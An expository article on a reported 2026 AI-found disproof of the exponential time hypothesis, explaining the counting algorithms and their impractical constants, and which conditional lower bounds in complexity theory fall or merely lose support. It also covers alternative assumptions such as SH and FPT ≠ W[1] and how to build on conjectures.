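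In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which states that for some constant ε > 0, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula with n variables in time 2^(εn). This means that better algorithms may lower the base of the exponential running time, but not arbitrarily close to 1. ETH is stronger than P ≠ NP, which rules out polynomial running times like n² or n¹⁰⁰ but would allow 2^√n.

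Researchers used ETH through reductions, which turn a 3-SAT formula into an instance of another problem. One such problem is Independent Set, which is to decide whether a network of N points contains a group of a given size with no two points linked. The reduction turns each three-entry clause into a triangle with its corners labelled by the entries, so a formula with m clauses becomes a network of 3m points. For each variable x, it also links every corner labelled x to every corner labelled "not x".

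If an assignment satisfies the formula, picking one true corner from each triangle gives m corners, no two of which are linked. Conversely, an independent set of m points must contain one corner from each triangle, and making those entries true satisfies the formula. So any fast algorithm for Independent Set also gives a fast algorithm for 3-SAT.

The remaining difficulty is that m can be much larger than n. The sparsification lemma deals with this by splitting any formula into a manageable number of formulas, each with a number of clauses proportional to n. So if ETH holds, no algorithm solves Independent Set in 2^(o(N)) time, where the exponent o(N) becomes a vanishing fraction of N as N grows.

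Other reductions enlarge the problem more. Making the network planar, so that no links cross, requires replacing each crossing with extra points, and a formula with s variables and clauses may produce about s² points. ETH then rules out only algorithms that run in 2^(o(√N)) time on networks of N points.

### The reported disproof

OpenAI's model found its disproof on 16 October and the company had checked it in Lean by the next day, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. The disproof is an algorithm that counts the satisfying assignments of a formula with at most k entries per clause, for any fixed k, in time

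2^(O(n · log log n / √log n))

The O allows for an unspecified constant factor. The fraction log log n / √log n tends to zero, so the exponent eventually falls below εn for every ε > 0. The fraction shrinks very slowly, from about 0.71 when n is a million to 0.36 when n is 10¹⁰⁰. Anthropic announced its own disproof on the same day.

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one version of OpenAI's method with two clauses, "x or y" and "y or z". Five of the eight possible assignments satisfy both. Because the clauses share y, one cannot count assignments for each clause separately and multiply. One can instead replace y in the second clause with the mixture (1 − T)y + Tz. At T = 0 the formula is unchanged. At T = 1 the second clause becomes "z or z", so the clauses no longer share a variable and the count is 3 × 1 = 3. As a polynomial in T, the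 count is 5 − 2T, so its value and slope at T = 1, where counting is easy, are enough to recover the original count of 5 at T = 0.

For large formulas, the algorithm needs many such replacements and an efficient way to calculate the slopes. OpenAI proves its best bound by a different method, which combines small tables of numbers along a network.

Neither method is useful in practice. If the hidden constant were 3, the general bound would beat trying every assignment only for formulas with more than about 10¹²⁶ variables. Dias and Lima also traced the constants through the proof for formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable. That proof guarantees a gain only when the total number of variables and clauses, written in binary, has more than a billion digits. Anthropic's algorithm seems no more practical. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026)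 finds, in a simplified model of running time, that no algorithm of a similar type offers a gain on general 3-SAT with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports that both companies published Lean versions along with their written proofs. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, OpenAI's formal proof establishes a slightly weaker bound than its paper, but it still refutes ETH. Anyone who needs the exact exponent therefore has to check the paper. The formal statement also deserves more scrutiny than a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, because it has to define what an algorithm is and how to count its steps.

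Impagliazzo and Paturi, who proposed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), and Ryan Williams of MIT, who had doubted it for years, are organising an independent review. They wrote that their involvement was not a certification, and they asked OpenAI for all its raw data, which the company agreed to publish. In November specialists still differed in how they described the result. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, treat ETH as false, while Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, writes "if the reported bounds hold".

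Two separately reported algorithms and a Lean check strongly support the disproof, and other researchers have already analysed and extended the methods. It is reasonable to expect the disproof to stand, but it has had less public checking than the Riemann proof.

Some complexity theorists feared for their work. According to NDTV, Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, told WIRED that about 50 of his papers might become irrelevant or need re-examination. In AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Williams said he felt vindicated, and Paturi said that research built around the hypothesis would not simply disappear. Impagliazzo would have preferred the discovery to come from a human who could explain how they thought of it.

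### Refuted, or only unsupported

The disproof refutes a lower bound if a fast 3-SAT algorithm gives a fast algorithm for the other problem. This requires a reduction from the other problem to 3-SAT, whereas the triangles turn 3-SAT into Independent Set. Independent Set can be reduced to 3-SAT with one variable for each of the N points, true if the point is in the group, and a clause for each link that stops both ends from being in it. A circuit that counts the chosen points adds only a number of variables proportional to N. The new 3-SAT algorithm then solves Independent Set in 2^(o(N)) time, which would be impossible if ETH were true. The same holds for Vertex Cover, which asks for a small group of points that touches every link.

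For other problems, this translation increases the exponent by more than the new algorithm reduces it. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives the example of problems whose solution has to be connected. A natural way to express this is to record, for each point, a neighbour on the way to a common root. Specifying one of N points takes about log N variables, so the formula has about N log N variables. The new algorithm reduces the exponent by a factor of only about √log N, so the running time is still worse than 2ᴺ. ETH no longer supports the lower bounds for such problems, but nobody has refuted those bounds in this way.

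A planar network is a simpler example of the same thing. Writing its independent-set problem as a formula takes about N variables, and the new algorithm then takes much longer than the 2^(O(√N)) that specialised algorithms already achieve. The new algorithm therefore does not show that 2^(o(√N)) is achievable.

Cluster Editing went through both stages. The problem is to add or delete at most k links in a network so that it splits into separate groups in which every pair of members is linked. Yixin Cao and Jianer Chen had conjectured that an algorithm could solve it in 2^(o(k)) time, apart from a factor that grows as a power of the network's size. Other researchers soon showed that the conjecture is false if ETH holds. The fast 3-SAT algorithm contradicted ETH, which reopened the conjecture but did not prove it. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) supplied the missing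 step, a way to turn any 3-SAT algorithm into one for Cluster Editing. If the new 3-SAT algorithms are correct, the conjecture is true. The conversion does not depend on them, so it would remain a theorem even if the review found a mistake in them.

More surprisingly, the edit distance theorem still rests on an open hypothesis, although the condition in Backurs and Indyk's title, "unless SETH is false", seems to have been met. SETH states, roughly, that the time needed to solve k-SAT approaches 2ⁿ as the permitted clause length k grows. The new algorithm refutes SETH too, because it is far faster than that for every fixed k. But Backurs and Indyk's proof shows that a much faster edit distance algorithm would give an algorithm with a running time of about 2^((1−ε)n) for formulas whose clauses can have any length. According to Brunner and colleagues, the hypothesis that no such algorithm exists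 is still open. OpenAI's bound isn't useful for these formulas because its hidden constant depends on k.

### Choosing a weaker assumption

Brunner and colleagues reject the claim that decades of research are now irrelevant, which they attribute to a WIRED headline. They recommend returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. For formulas of total length L, with clauses of any length, SH rules out a running time of 2^(L^(1−ε)) for every ε > 0. It excludes an exponent such as L^0.99 but allows L/√log L, so the new algorithms do not contradict it.

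They prove that most old reductions carry over with a small loss. If a reduction turns a formula of size s into a problem of size about sᵇ, SH rules out a running time of

2^(N^(1/b − ε))

for every ε > 0. For Independent Set, b is 1, so the bound changes from 2^(o(N)) to 2^(N^(1−ε)). For planar networks b is 2, and the exponent changes from o(√N) to N^(1/2−ε).

The loss matters when a bound depends on a logarithm. Suppose some pairs of points in a k × k grid are linked, and the task is to choose one point from each row so that every two chosen points are linked. There are kᵏ choices, and trying them all takes 2^(O(k log k)) time. ETH implied that no algorithm could do substantially better, but SH cannot rule out one that takes 2^(O(k)) time. The complexity theorist Stefan Szeider has proposed assuming the stronger bound for this problem directly, since the new algorithms are not known to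 violate it.

Molter assumes another conjecture, FPT ≠ W[1]. It states that no algorithm can find k mutually linked points among n in time F(k)·nᶜ, where F is any computable function and the exponent c does not grow with k. From it he re-proves seven lower bounds, most in nearly their original form. These bounds rule out an algorithm only if one can compute how large the input must be before a given saving appears.

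ETH implies both SH and FPT ≠ W[1], so each of these is at least as likely to be true as ETH. A researcher who needs only SH therefore takes an unnecessary risk by assuming ETH. Many did so because ETH was convenient and gave cleaner bounds, which was reasonable as long as they stated the assumption openly. SH and FPT ≠ W[1] could also be false, and Brunner and colleagues already list weaker conjectures to use if SH is false.

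### When to build on a conjecture

Before 2026, the evidence for the Riemann hypothesis included trillions of calculated zeros of the zeta function and a proof of the corresponding hypothesis for curves over finite fields. The main evidence for ETH was that nobody had found a fast enough algorithm. This was weaker evidence than it seemed, because experiments would never have revealed an algorithm that shows a gain only beyond 10¹²⁶ variables.

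A doubtful conjecture can still be worth working with. Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare* quotes an interview in which Williams says of SETH, "If I believe that it's false, then I get good ideas." His attempts to refute it failed, but they led him to faster algorithms for other problems. Reductions also remain useful whether or not the conjecture is true, because they relate the difficulty of two problems. The danger is that people treat a conditional lower bound as final, stop looking for algorithms, and might miss possibilities such as Cao and Chen's conjecture.

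Building on a conjecture is therefore easiest to defend when the paper states the exact version it needs, uses the weakest version that will do, and proves something that would still be informative if the conjecture were false. Using an unproven result as if it were settled, as group theorists did before 2004, carries the same risk without warning readers.

Good records make the repair much faster. Brunner and colleagues could recalculate more than a dozen bounds in one table because the original papers recorded how much each reduction enlarges a formula. Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof also lists the published results that the Lean code uses. Ordinary citations are not enough. A list of papers that cite Impagliazzo and Paturi, for example, does not show which ones assume ETH, which prove something about it and which only mention the subject in their introductions.

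A more useful database would record each theorem's exact assumptions and the step where its proof uses them. For Hooley's theorem it would list the Dedekind zeta functions, and for edit distance it would specify clauses of any length. It would also record whether the converse has been proved. If it has, disproving the assumption would refute the theorem; otherwise, it would only leave the theorem unproved. Lean can list the axioms automatically for formal proofs. For the existing literature, somebody would have to read the papers. Perhaps AI systems could do a first pass, with people checking the entries that many other results depend on.
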